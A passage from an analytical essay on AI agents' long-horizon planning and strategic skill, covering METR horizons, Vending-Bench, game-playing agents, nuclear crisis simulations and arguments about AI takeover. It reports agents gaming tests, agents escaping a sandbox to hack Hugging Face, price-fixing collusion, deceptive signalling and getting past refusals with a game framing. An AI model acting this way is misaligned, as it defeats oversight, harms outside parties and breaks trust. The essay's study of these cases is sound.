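where t is the length of the task, T is the horizon and k sets how steeply success falls. If T is four hours and k is 1, the agent finishes 80 per cent of one-hour tasks, 50 per cent of four-hour tasks and 20 per cent of 16-hour tasks.

The human times are for someone new to the project, such as a freelance contractor. Someone who already knew the project would need less. Nearly all the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

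METR's time horizon measures whether an agent can finish long tasks, not how far ahead it looks. METR excludes work that splits into independent pieces, so it would count 1,000 one-hour maths problems as one-hour tasks. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem. An agent must use what it learned earlier, but it can succeed by responding well to each problem as it appears, without foreseeing later ones.

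The tasks also leave out much of what makes strategy difficult. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* includes several complaints that METR itself had listed: no task involves other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few punish mistakes.

### Why readings above 16 hours are doubtful

The first four rows below come from METR (2026), which re-estimated its horizons in January with a larger set of tasks. In March, METR corrected an error that had modestly raised some recent values. The last row comes from Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026).

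| Model | 50% task time horizon | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

The ranges widen because METR has few long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the January set would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those. To find the task length at which an agent's success rate drops to 50 per cent, METR also needs tasks that the agent fails. As Lee points out, Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, which left little evidence for an upper limit.

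In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 is therefore among the last that the tasks could support, and even it is very uncertain.

Cheating can also make a model's time horizon hard to measure. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited faults in the tests or broke their rules more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. Its measured horizon depended heavily on how METR counted those attempts.

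METR has since turned to harder and more open-ended work. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including a competition in AI research and a set of conceptual arguments. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published a broader update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that called for judgement. They were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

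That weakness matters for long plans. A researcher may wait months to learn whether a project was worth starting, so choosing one requires something like a value function, a way to estimate in advance how well the project will turn out. This judgement is difficult to teach because training works best where a program can check the answer immediately.

### Two models of failure

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha, Arun and colleagues applied the formula for errors at each step to language models. They argued that small gains in accuracy can greatly increase the length of the tasks the models complete.

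The researchers wanted to test whether models could carry out a plan, separately from whether they could devise one, so they gave each model the plan and all the knowledge it needed. The model received a list of words, each with a number attached. At every turn the researchers named some of the words, and the model had to look up their numbers and add them to a running total.

Models that almost never made a mistake on a single turn still went wrong over many turns, though larger models lasted longer. This was partly because a model became more likely to make new mistakes when the record of earlier turns contained its own errors, and making the model larger did not fix this. Reasoning before each answer helped, and with it GPT-5 could carry out more than 1,000 steps in one go. Even a 50 per cent chance of getting 1,000 steps right requires an accuracy of about 99.93 per cent per step.

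Toby Ord replaced steps with time in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). Suppose an agent runs the same risk of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, measured in human time. Its chance of finishing a task of length t is then

2^(−t/H)

where H, the *half-life*, is the same as the 50 per cent horizon. Ord found that this simple model fitted METR's early data fairly well. It makes high reliability look very distant. An agent with a half-life of 12 hours would finish 80 per cent of tasks lasting 3.9 hours, but it would reach 99 per cent only on tasks of about 10 minutes.

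Newer data from OpenAI allow a rough check of the half-life model. The Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives the share of shorter and longer research tasks that the company's coding agents completed on their own. The longer tasks take about twice as long, so the model predicts that their success rate will be the square of the rate for the shorter ones.

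| | Success on 2–4 hour tasks | Half-life prediction for 4–8 hours | Actual success on 4–8 hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 23% | 5% | 13% |
| Autumn 2026 | 46% | 21% | 35% |

Success fell much more slowly with task length than it would have if the risk of failure were constant. There is also no sign that earlier mistakes made later ones more likely, as they did in Sinha and colleagues' experiment. Programmers' tools may explain some of the difference, because an agent can run its code, see that it fails and fix it. Nothing in the adding task revealed an error. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper on the horizon, credits much of the growth in horizons to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes.

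A mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same pattern. If half the tasks had a half-life of one hour and the other half had a half-life of 12 hours, the agent would finish 48 per cent of three-hour tasks and 36 per cent of six-hour tasks, very close to OpenAI's autumn figures.

METR's results for GPT-5 support this explanation. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had an even chance of success on every task, it would succeed in six out of six attempts on fewer than 2 per cent of them. Success rates for OpenAI's agents also vary widely by type of work. The agents succeeded in 79 per cent of attempts to monitor the training of a model, but in only 29 per cent of attempts to build environments for training and testing one.

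An agent's weakest skill can therefore limit a plan more than the plan's length does. A plan requiring one task of each of those two types would succeed about 23 per cent of the time if the results were independent.

OpenAI's figures also come from tasks that its employees chose to hand over, and the company warns that the selection may have changed as the models improved. If employees delegated only the most promising long tasks, success would appear to fall more slowly with task length than it really does.

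By the half-life formula, the agents' failure rate fell by almost half between March and the autumn in both bands. If the later figures are for October, METR's trend since 2023, in which the horizon doubles every 131 days, would have cut the failure rate by about two thirds by then. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues more generally that agents' horizons on real work at OpenAI and Google are much shorter than forecasts based on METR's chart, and that the gap is growing. The comparison involves different tasks and different ways of judging success, so it doesn't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly. It is a good reason not to assume that a horizon measured on tidy software tasks applies to other work.

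### A simulated year in business

*Vending-Bench* (2025), by Backlund and Petersson of the AI testing company Andon Labs, tests how well an agent runs a simulated business, where its earlier decisions affect its later results. An agent starts with $500 and manages a vending machine, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model at the time, finished with about $2,200 on average. A person who tried the test once finished with $844.

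Every model had runs that collapsed. In some, the agent misread delivery dates or forgot what it had ordered, and then rarely recovered. The Cognitive Revolution's *Autonomous Organizations* describes a run in which profits fell and Claude 3.5 Sonnet emailed the FBI about a cybercrime it had imagined. Language models can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called the *context window*. Backlund and Petersson found no clear connection between the collapses and the point at which this window filled up.

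The current version, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, lasts a full simulated year and adds suppliers who try to cheat the agent. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* reports that a run involves 3,000 to 6,000 messages and 60 to 100 million tokens of output. The context window holds only 69,000 tokens, about a thousandth of that output, and the software removes older text. To stick to a plan for months, the agent must write it down and look it up again, and the test provides notes and reminders for this.

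In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 finished with an average of just over $8,000 across five runs, and Gemini 3 Pro with just under $5,500, Futurism reported. Andon Labs has estimated that a good strategy could earn about $63,000, so both models missed most of the available profit. In August 2026, Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* reported an average of $11,182 for Claude Opus 5 in a different test, where it competed against rival models.

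Turning $500 into $8,000 over a simulated year requires consistency, and an early profit helps because it pays for more stock. It probably requires much less foresight than the length of the run suggests. Orders arrive within days or weeks, and the agent can change its prices whenever sales are poor. An agent that planned a few weeks ahead and corrected its mistakes would do nearly as well as one that planned further ahead. These scores are therefore better evidence that newer models can keep a business running than that they can plan a year ahead.

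### A slow threat in Civilization

Short-sightedness hurts a player's results more directly in strategy games. In *Civilization VI*, each player develops a civilisation over hundreds of turns and can win in six ways, including science, conquest, religion and culture. *I Gave an AI a Civilization to Run. It Built a Nuke* (2026) describes CivBench, a test in which language models play the game through 76 text-based tools. Its creator, who builds AI for governments, tested four leading models.

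Halfway through one game, the agent was winning. It dominated trade, had alliances on every border and was close to a diplomatic victory. But French culture had been spreading through every city on the map for about a hundred turns, and by the time the agent recognised the threat, it had no peaceful way to stop it. On turn 305 it destroyed the French city of Toulouse with two nuclear devices. France still won, by a different route from the one the agent was trying to block.

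The agent was successfully carrying out a long-term plan but lost track of someone else's. Looking further ahead would not have helped while its understanding of the current situation left out the French advance.

The agent's tools are partly to blame. A person playing the game sees the map, moving units and pop-up notices all at once. The agent got a four-line text overview with no map, and it learned of a nearby enemy only if it asked for a list of its own units. The creator calls this the "sensorium effect", meaning that an agent that must request each piece of information misses whatever it doesn't think to ask about.

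But better tools would not have been enough. In another game, France spread Catholicism for 76 turns while the agent, playing India, concentrated on science. The agent had tools for tracking religion, and it had standing instructions to use them, but it failed to do so. That is a limit of the model, or at least of how it combines its instructions with its current work. These accounts describe individual games, chosen partly because they are striking, so they cannot show how often such failures happen.

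Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SAGA*, provide a more systematic comparison in CivRealm, a test based on a free game in the style of *Civilization*. They left the language model itself unchanged and altered the system around it:

- A program translated map coordinates into short sentences, such as how far away an enemy was and in which direction.
- The planner received a short summary and asked for details only when it needed them. It wrote separate plans for separate areas, so that an approaching army would not cancel the construction of a granary.
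- Every six turns, the system checked its progress and set new short-term goals. After each game, it recorded lessons for the next.

The agents that Jin and colleagues used for comparison tended to build too many soldiers and neglect their cities, because they put visible threats ahead of investments that would help later. The new system had a higher average score than all five and did significantly better than each of them in city development. Removing any of the additions made it worse. It did better in its fifth game than in its first on each of four maps.

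Much of a model's apparent short-sightedness can therefore come from how a system presents information and divides up decisions. But Jin and colleagues also wrote human strategic knowledge into the instructions, such as what to pay attention to and what makes a good goal. They say a language model cannot reliably do this kind of strategic thinking without that knowledge. An agent can fail by dropping its plan too easily, but also by holding to it too long. Programmers had to add a rule that interrupts the current plan when enemies come near, because otherwise the planner would keep ordering expansion during an attack.

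### Strategic drift in StarCraft II

Wu and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning*, use the term *strategic drift* for a series of decisions that each make sense locally but no longer form a coherent strategy. They studied it in StarCraft II, a real-time war game that runs for thousands of steps, where a player has to balance gathering resources, developing technology and fighting.

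EpicStar gives a language model a memory of successful play. The memory holds 4,592 moments recorded from five games that a conventional program with fixed rules won. During a new game, EpicStar finds moments that resemble the current one and reuses the actions taken then. At intervals, the language model looks at recent changes and proposes new actions, which EpicStar fits in among the reused ones.

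Wu and Hu compared EpicStar with an earlier method that instead gives the model a running summary of the game. The opponents were the game's built-in players at level 5 (roughly beginner standard) and level 6 (above the human average).

| Opponent | Language model | Games won with running summaries | Games won with EpicStar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 5 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 55% | 57.5% |
| Level 5 | GPT-4 Turbo | 60% | 75% |
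| Level 6 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 8% | 15% |
| Level 6 | GPT-4o mini | no comparison | 30% |

These differences are less certain than they look. EpicStar played 40 games with most models and 20 with GPT-4 Turbo, so it leads by one game in the first row and three in the second. The figures for running summaries come from an earlier paper, and Wu and Hu had since changed parts of the interface. All the models are several generations old.

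Removing parts of EpicStar gave a more informative result. With GPT-4o mini at level 5, the full system won 67.5 per cent of games. When Wu and Hu switched off new proposals and made the system rely on remembered games, it still won 60 per cent. At level 6, the same change cut the rate from 30 to 17.5 per cent. Memory could keep the agent to a good strategy against a weak opponent, but against a stronger one the agent also had to adapt. That strategy came from a program written by people, so the experiment tests how well a language model follows and adjusts a good strategy, not whether it could invent one.

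### A real shop

Andon Labs has also put agents in charge of real vending machines. By August 2025 it had installed seven in the offices of AI companies and related businesses, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). The agents decide what to stock, where to buy it and what to charge, and they take customer requests by chat. People can restock the machines for a fee.

The best-documented case is *Project Vend*, in which Anthropic had Claude 3.7 Sonnet run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The shop lost money. The agent sold metal cubes for less than they cost and let customers talk it into discounts. When an employee questioned the discounts, it announced a plan to end them. It had the means to record this plan, but within days it was again giving discounts to customers who asked.

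Anthropic described a second phase in December 2025. The shop used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, with better tools for tracking customers, stock and costs, and another agent acted as chief executive. Weeks with a loss became rare. Anthropic credited much of the improvement to required procedures, such as checking prices and delivery times before making an offer. The chief executive agent was supposed to impose financial discipline, but it helped less because it approved far more requests for generous terms than it refused.

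The model, the tools and the rules all changed between the phases, so the results cannot show how much each contributed. The procedures did address the failure that had ruined the discount plan, because they no longer left the agent to decide afresh each time. The customers, who were Anthropic employees, remained a problem. They enjoyed trying to trick the agent and, unlike simulated suppliers, were not limited to tricks that a designer had thought of. At one point the agent was ready to sign a contract fixing the price of a future delivery of onions, which US law forbids.

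### The Hugging Face incident

The most serious known case outside a simulation took place in July 2026. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking abilities when some of them escaped the test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR examined the agents' behaviour in a report that August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

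In METR's account, the agents seem mainly to have wanted to understand how the test's scoring worked, and stealing the answers was apparently not their main aim. Their goal therefore came from the task they were given, which suggests that the attack, despite its scale, was not part of a long-range plan to gain power. An agent that wanted a lasting position in the outside world would have had reasons to look beyond the score and to avoid an intrusion that people were likely to discover and stop.

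The incident fits step-by-step opportunism better than a plan laid in advance. Each agent could take whatever opening it found and move on to the next obstacle, as it would when debugging a program. This is an inference from the motive and the setting, and it does not rule out planning over hours or days, which cooperation among hundreds of agents may well have required. Investigators also cannot be certain of a motive they reconstruct from an agent's messages and written reasoning, because a model's stated reasons may not be the ones that determined its actions.

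Cooperation could also have made long plans less necessary. With a shared board, an agent could start from what others had found, so the group might get through a long series of obstacles even if no single agent foresaw more than the next few.

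## Language-model agents against rivals: anticipation, bluff and escalation

A rival changes its plans in response to what an agent does, unlike a software bug or the scripted suppliers in a simulated business. To out-plan a rival, an agent must therefore predict the rival's responses.

Studies of this ability can show three different things: that an agent writes about what its opponent is thinking, that it correctly predicts what the opponent will do, or that it wins because of that prediction. A poker player can wrongly write that an opponent is bluffing and still win with the better hand, or predict every opponent correctly and keep losing because it never acts on those predictions. Language models write fluently about almost anything, so a shrewd paragraph about a rival is weak evidence that the model can predict or beat that rival.

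### Cicero

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players represent the European powers before the First World War. They negotiate in private, write down their moves and reveal them at the same time. A player can rarely advance far without help, but nothing forces anyone to keep a promise. In 2022, researchers at Meta described in *Science* a program called Cicero that played this game with people and exchanged typed messages with them.

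Cicero used separate parts for planning and talking. The planner predicted every player's next moves from the position and the conversation so far. It then refined these predictions by assuming that players wanted to do well but would play in recognisably human ways, and chose Cicero's own moves in response. For example, if the planner predicted that Germany would break a promise to stay out of Belgium, Cicero could defend Belgium. A language model wrote messages that fitted the moves Cicero intended to make and the ones it was trying to get the other player to make.

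Over 40 games in an anonymous online league, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10 per cent of those who played more than once. Because its predictions helped to determine every move, this is fairly direct evidence that a program can benefit from anticipating people, but weaker evidence that it could persuade them. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024) studied about two dozen further games and found that Cicero consistently outplayed people but had difficulty with deception and persuasion, so its success seems to have depended more on tactics than on negotiation.

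### Three models in a nuclear crisis

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested general-purpose language models without a planner like Cicero's, which was built for one game. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On every turn, each model went through three phases:

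1. **Reflection:** it assessed the situation, the opponent's honesty and its own abilities.
2. **Forecast:** it predicted the opponent's next action.
3. **Decision:** it announced a *signal*, meaning what it said it would do, and chose an *action*, which could be different.

Both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, which Payne scored from −95 for complete surrender to 1000 for all-out nuclear war. The models saw descriptions of the options but not the scores. The side that escalated more gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a lead of five points ended the game. Nuclear-level actions carried a 5 to 15 per cent risk of an accident that escalated them by one to three steps. Only the side that had the accident knew the extra escalation was unintended.

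Each model could compare its opponent's signals with its actions over the last five turns, and also saw a longer record of serious betrayals that faded by about 15 per cent a turn. GPT-5.2's actions matched its signals 75 per cent of the time, Claude's 72 per cent and Gemini's 50 per cent. Claude matched its signals in 84 per cent of its low-level actions, but went further than it had announced in 70 per cent of its middle-level actions and 60 per cent of its high-level ones. Its opponents did not adapt, although this pattern was visible in their records.

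Payne interprets this as a deliberate strategy of building trust and then exploiting it. That may be right, but the design makes it hard to confirm. The paper's appendix describes signals in one place as a way to communicate before acting, and in another as visible to the opponent only on the following turn. If the second description is correct, a signal could not mislead the opponent about the current turn and could only affect the sender's reputation.

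### How well the models predicted each other

The table shows each model's results and forecast accuracy, excluding games it played against itself. A positive figure in the third column means the model expected its opponents to be milder than they were.

| Model | Average error in points | Average underestimate of the opponent | Forecasts within 50 points | Wins and losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
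| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | −6 | 66% | 8–4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | +43 | 59% | 6–6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | −55 | 51% | 4–8 |

These forecasts are less impressive than they look, because the options are unevenly spaced on the scale. Every conventional action, from a diplomatic protest to all-out war, scores between 3 and 100. A model that always predicted a limited border incursion, which scores 50, would be within 50 points whether its opponent recalled an ambassador or bombed targets deep inside its territory. Near the top, neighbouring options are at least 50 points apart and often more than 100.

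Some of GPT-5.2's forecasts were also easy. More than a quarter of its predictions came from the 40-turn game against itself, in which neither side went further than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. To show skill, a model would have to predict better than a simple rule, such as assuming that the opponent will repeat its last action, but Payne does not report that comparison.

The best forecaster won most often and the worst won least. But with only three models, the two rankings would match by chance one time in six. Players also have little reason to forecast under these rules. If territory depends on the gap between the two actions, a higher action gains more ground whatever the opponent does, and the main reasons to hold back are damage to one's own forces and the danger of mutual destruction. In rock-paper-scissors, by contrast, the right choice depends entirely on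 what the opponent is about to do.

Payne argues that the models' reasoning influences their decisions, partly because Claude had both the best forecasts and the best results, and partly because it kept to a limit it had stated. A researcher could test this more directly, because the simulation passes each model's forecast to the step where it chooses an action. They could replace the forecast with a false one and see whether the model acted differently and lost more often. Jenner and colleagues did something similar when they swapped activations inside Leela's network.

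The models' written assessments of one another were often perceptive. The simulation required these assessments on every turn, including an estimate of how well the opponent could predict the model's own moves, although Payne says that the models produced them unprompted. It also required the signal separately from the action, which encourages a model to consider making them different. The models still had to work out what to write and whether to deceive.

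### What changed under a deadline

Nine games had no deadline apart from a 40-turn limit. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and whoever held more territory at the deadline won.

| Model | Wins and losses without a deadline | Wins and losses with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 |

Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was so restrained that its opponents could safely push it back. With a deadline, its average action rose from 78 points to 200. It used nuclear weapons in one of its six games without a deadline and in all eight games with one. Gemini chose all-out nuclear war once. GPT-5.2 never deliberately chose it, but accidents twice escalated its lesser nuclear actions to that level.

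In one 12-turn game, Claude was about four points ahead on turn 11 and one point short of victory. It wrote that GPT-5.2 had not followed through on earlier nuclear signals. It correctly warned that desperation might now change that, but predicted only a nuclear demonstration, scored at 250. GPT-5.2 instead threatened to destroy Claude's cities, scored at 850, and won the game.

Gemini made the same kind of mistake in another game. It wrote that GPT-5.2's habit of "crying wolf" might conceal a real strike, but still predicted only a threat, and lost to a nuclear attack. Both models gave too much weight to GPT-5.2's past behaviour and too little to its new incentives. A planner that thought ahead would expect a rival to behave differently on the last turn, when it has no later position to protect.

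GPT-5.2's late attacks resemble the strategy of an optimizer that builds a misleading record and then exploits it. Payne says GPT-5.2 "weaponized" its reputation, but admits this may not have been intentional. In the game he describes in most detail, GPT-5.2 announced the attack it then chose, although an accident made the attack larger. An agent can therefore surprise its rivals by responding to a change in its situation, without having planned the surprise.

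The effect of the deadline is uncertain. If it made no difference, randomly dividing GPT-5.2's six wins among its 12 games would produce a split this lopsided about 6 per cent of the time. Payne acknowledges that he also used different scenarios for games with and without a deadline. He told the models in one deadline scenario that whoever struck first would probably survive, and in another that "all options must be considered". But GPT-5.2 also won all four of its games in the two less extreme deadline scenarios, so the alarming language probably does not explain the whole change.

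Gains in this game were easy to lose. The lead changed hands in 17 of the 21 games, and in the 12-turn game a single large escalation wiped out everything Claude had gained. Predicting a rival well for ten turns gives an agent little lasting advantage if it can lose its whole lead through one bad forecast on the eleventh.

### Scripts, rules and missing human players

Payne based the two countries on the United States and the Soviet Union of about 1960, so the models may have been acting out a familiar story. The briefing described one leader as unpredictable, cunning and prone to dramatic gestures. Gemini often wrote that its reputation for unpredictability was a strategic asset, which Payne likens to Richard Nixon's "madman theory". Claude wrote much the same when it played that leader.

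Payne replies that the models behaved very differently despite the same briefings, and that each kept its style whichever country it played. That shows the script did not dictate their behaviour, but the models could still have been acting out a Cold War script, each in its own style. A better check would be to run the same game without the Cold War details, for instance as a dispute between two companies over a shared warehouse.

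Presenting a decision as a game can change what a model does. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. When the researchers presented the same decision as a move in an academic game, all nine models took part. A model that launches missiles in a game might therefore refuse to recommend a launch to a real government. It might also be easy to get around that refusal by describing a real crisis as a game.

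The rules may also have encouraged escalation. In Payne's simulation, a threat to destroy cities gained no more territory than a lesser threat until one side had used a nuclear weapon. Nuclear weapons appeared in 95 per cent of the games, and no model chose any of the eight options for giving ground. It is hard to say how much of this behaviour came from the models rather than the rules, because giving ground also moved a player closer to defeat.

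League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, had AI players manage a border dispute between two nuclear powers. The players avoided war but carried out nuclear demonstrations. When one side was given new tactical nuclear weapons, the players again avoided war, and there were no demonstrations. So language models do not resort to nuclear escalation in every such crisis, but this game differed from Payne's in too many ways to identify why the results differed.

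Payne's study had no human players, which makes it harder to separate the models' tendencies from the effects of the rules. He cites a 2024 experiment in which Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive and did not respond meaningfully to differences between opponents. But those models are now old, and the experiment cannot show how people would have played Payne's game. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) mentions earlier research in which heavily computerised war games were more likely to lead to the use of nuclear weapons, so people might have escalated in Payne's simulation too.

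Even a war game with human players would not establish that a model is fit to advise a government. According to an article from the US Army War College, A. Blair Wilcox and C. Anthony Pfaff have proposed that the army use war games as a "stress test" for generative AI. A stress test can reveal a failure, but passing one is little evidence of how a model would behave in conditions the test left out. Someone who tested GPT-5.2 only in Payne's open-ended games would have judged it too timid and learned nothing about how it behaves near a deadline.

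*MA-Bench* (2026) makes a related complaint that research on language models in military decisions has concentrated on how they behave and neglected how competent they are. Allen and McDonald (2026) go further and argue that no existing benchmark adequately captures strategic decisions, which involve uncertainty, irreversible moves, and feedback that arrives late or is hard to interpret. In Payne's game, by contrast, players learned the result of every action as soon as the turn ended.

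### Price-fixing, poker and Werewolf

In business, an agent can also profit by cooperating with its rivals. Vending-Bench Arena, from Andon Labs, puts several agents in charge of competing vending machines at the same location. The agents can email and trade with one another, and each is scored on its own money. Andon Labs has described a run in which Claude Opus 4.6 persuaded its competitors to fix prices.

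A high balance in such a test could come from predicting competitors or from agreeing with them not to compete. In the market of firms A and B, an agreement to produce 3 each would earn each firm 18, the same amount A earns by moving first and foreseeing B's reply. To tell the two apart, a researcher would have to read the agents' messages or stop them from communicating.

Kaggle, a data-science platform owned by Google, runs Game Arena, a series of contests between language models. It began with chess in 2025 and added poker and Werewolf in 2026. Poker shows how a player can win without predicting a particular opponent. Suppose the pot holds 100 chips and a player bets another 100. The opponent must risk 100 chips to win 200, so calling is profitable only if more than a third of such bets are bluffs. If exactly a third are bluffs, the opponent has nothing to exploit, and the player can work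 out that fraction without knowing anything about the opponent.

A player who predicts the opponent can earn more. A bluff with a worthless hand might win 100 chips if the opponent folds and lose 100 if the opponent calls. Against an opponent who folds 60 per cent of the time, that bluff gains an average of 20 chips, so the player should bluff more often. A poker ranking combines skill at predicting opponents with skill that doesn't depend on prediction. To measure prediction separately, researchers could have a model play a program that folds too often and see whether the model starts to bluff more.

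In Werewolf, a few players are secretly werewolves, and the others try to identify them through discussion and vote them out. A villager's votes directly measure how well it predicts who the werewolves are, unlike its team's overall result. If two of a villager's seven fellow players are werewolves, a random vote is right 29 per cent of the time. A villager who does much better than that is reading the other players well, even if the others ignore its advice and the village loses.

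### Skill that depends on the game

*Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues, 2026) compared ten openly available models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Every pair played single rounds of five classic games, with 300 repetitions. The table shows four models' average payoffs in three of the games, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Chicken | Output duopoly | Sealed-bid auction |
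|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.1 3B | 87.5 | 26.0 | 74.3 |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 69.6 | 7.8 | 73.7 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 83.7 | 42.0 | 71.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69.9 | 48.9 | 73.8 |

The largest model did best in the duopoly but was among the worst in Chicken, where two players decide whether to dare or give way and both suffer if both dare. Across all the games, larger models earned only slightly more. In a fourth game, where players divide troops among several battlefields, every model finished within two points of 50, so none had much advantage.

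The smallest Granite model did well in Chicken and the auction without needing to anticipate anyone. It never dared in Chicken, while the 8B version dared 96 per cent of the time and earned much less. In the auction, it always bid exactly what the item was worth to it, which is the best strategy whatever the others bid, because the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Mammadli and colleagues measured the models' earnings but not their predictions, and the models saw only the current round, so they could not learn an opponent's habits.

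Mammadli and colleagues then let a program choose which model to send into each of 300 rounds against an unknown opponent. In every game, a simple statistical method that tracked past results did better than the other methods in the main comparison. The method that prompted a language model to reflect on what had happened so far came last overall, which is another reason not to assume that a model that can write about a contest is good at it. Even the best method earned less than the best single model would have.

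The study also shows that such comparisons need many games, because the number of detectable differences between models levelled off only at about 150 repetitions per pairing. Each pair of Payne's models met six times. His game has many more decisions per match, so it may need fewer matches, but six are very few for ranking players whose behaviour varies from game to game.

### Training a model to anticipate its opponent

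Developers need not wait for models to get better at prediction by accident. He, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Strat-Reasoner*, describe a training method for two-player games in which the players take turns. Before each move, the model has to write down:

- what the opponent was trying to do on its last move;
- what the opponent expects the model to do now;
- what the model itself intends;
- what the opponent will do next.

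The opponent writes down its own intentions and predictions in the same way, so the training program can check three of the model's statements. It compares the guessed intention with the opponent's stated intention, the guessed expectation with the opponent's stated prediction, and the guessed next move with the move the opponent makes. A copy of the original language model scores each match from 0 to 1, and the program averages the scores. If the model scores 0.9 for intention, 0.6 for expectation and 0.3 for the next move, the average is 0.6.

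The program has the model produce several versions of its reasoning for the same turn and reinforces those that score above the group's average. It also rewards good results in the game. Without that reward, a model could learn to make its opponent predictable instead of beating it, for example by always choosing moves with one obvious reply.

He and colleagues report an average improvement of 22.1 per cent across several games, including cooperative ones. Because their method rewards correct prediction, their study comes closer than Payne's to connecting prediction with better play. But the method also rewards good results, so the figure alone does not show how much of the gain comes from anticipating the opponent.

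Training with this method also requires access to the opponent's private reasoning. A developer can easily get this by having its own models play one another. A rival company or government will not share its reasoning, so a model trained this way would have to apply to people what it learned from other models. The chess program Maia learned to predict people's moves from a huge number of human games on Lichess, but there is no comparable record of what negotiators and executives were thinking when they made their decisions.

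## How predictable the world is, and whether better strategists win

An AI system could predict people well and still gain little from it if events are too unpredictable for long plans to work. Barak and Edelman, two computer scientists, based an essay on this possibility in November 2022. Scott Aaronson noted in *Reform AI Alignment* that their views closely matched his own. When they posted the essay to the forum LessWrong, Barak and Edelman said it reflected Barak's opinions more than Edelman's, and Edelman later conceded some points to critics.

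Their argument has four steps:

1. The further ahead a forecast reaches, the less a sophisticated forecaster gains over a simple rule.
2. Extra ability to process information is therefore worth most over short and medium horizons.
3. An AI system with long-term goals would face people who have powerful short-term AI systems of their own.
4. Against such opponents, it would have no decisive advantage.

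A goal is long-term in this sense if it requires planning as far ahead, and around as many other agents, as taking over the world would. Raising a company's value over the next decade qualifies, but winning a chess game or designing a bridge does not, because people can judge the result when the work is done. Engineers can test a bridge's design before anyone builds it, even though the bridge has to stand for decades.

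Barak and Edelman accept, for the sake of argument, that somebody will build a powerful AI with long-term goals. But they think humans could lose control only if such systems were the only powerful ones, and they deny that this will happen. They imagine two competing companies, one run entirely by an AI and the other by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers. An AI adviser has to explain each proposal in terms people can check, such as selling at a loss to gain market share. An AI chief executive might follow a strategy that has no short explanation, like a queen sacrifice in chess that only a vast tree of moves can justify. Its board would have to trust it blindly, and Barak and Edelman see almost no evidence that such strategies work outside games.

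One reader replied that an AI needs to find only one strategy of this kind that people can't match. That objection is fair if the gains are irreversible, because elaborate planning can gain little on average and still gain a great deal in one case.

### How far ahead forecasts beat simple rules

Barak and Edelman's main example is the weather. According to *How Reliable Are Weather Forecasts?*, from the US weather agency NOAA, a five-day forecast is right about 90 per cent of the time and a seven-day forecast about 80 per cent. A forecast for ten days or more is right only about half the time.

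Better data would improve forecasts, up to a point. In *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (2019), Zhang, Sun and colleagues estimated that cutting errors in the starting data to a tenth would extend useful forecasts of daily weather by up to five days. Better methods also help within that range. In *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning* (2024), Price and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that their AI model GenCast beat the leading conventional system on 97 per cent of 1,320 measures, in forecasts up to 15 days ahead.

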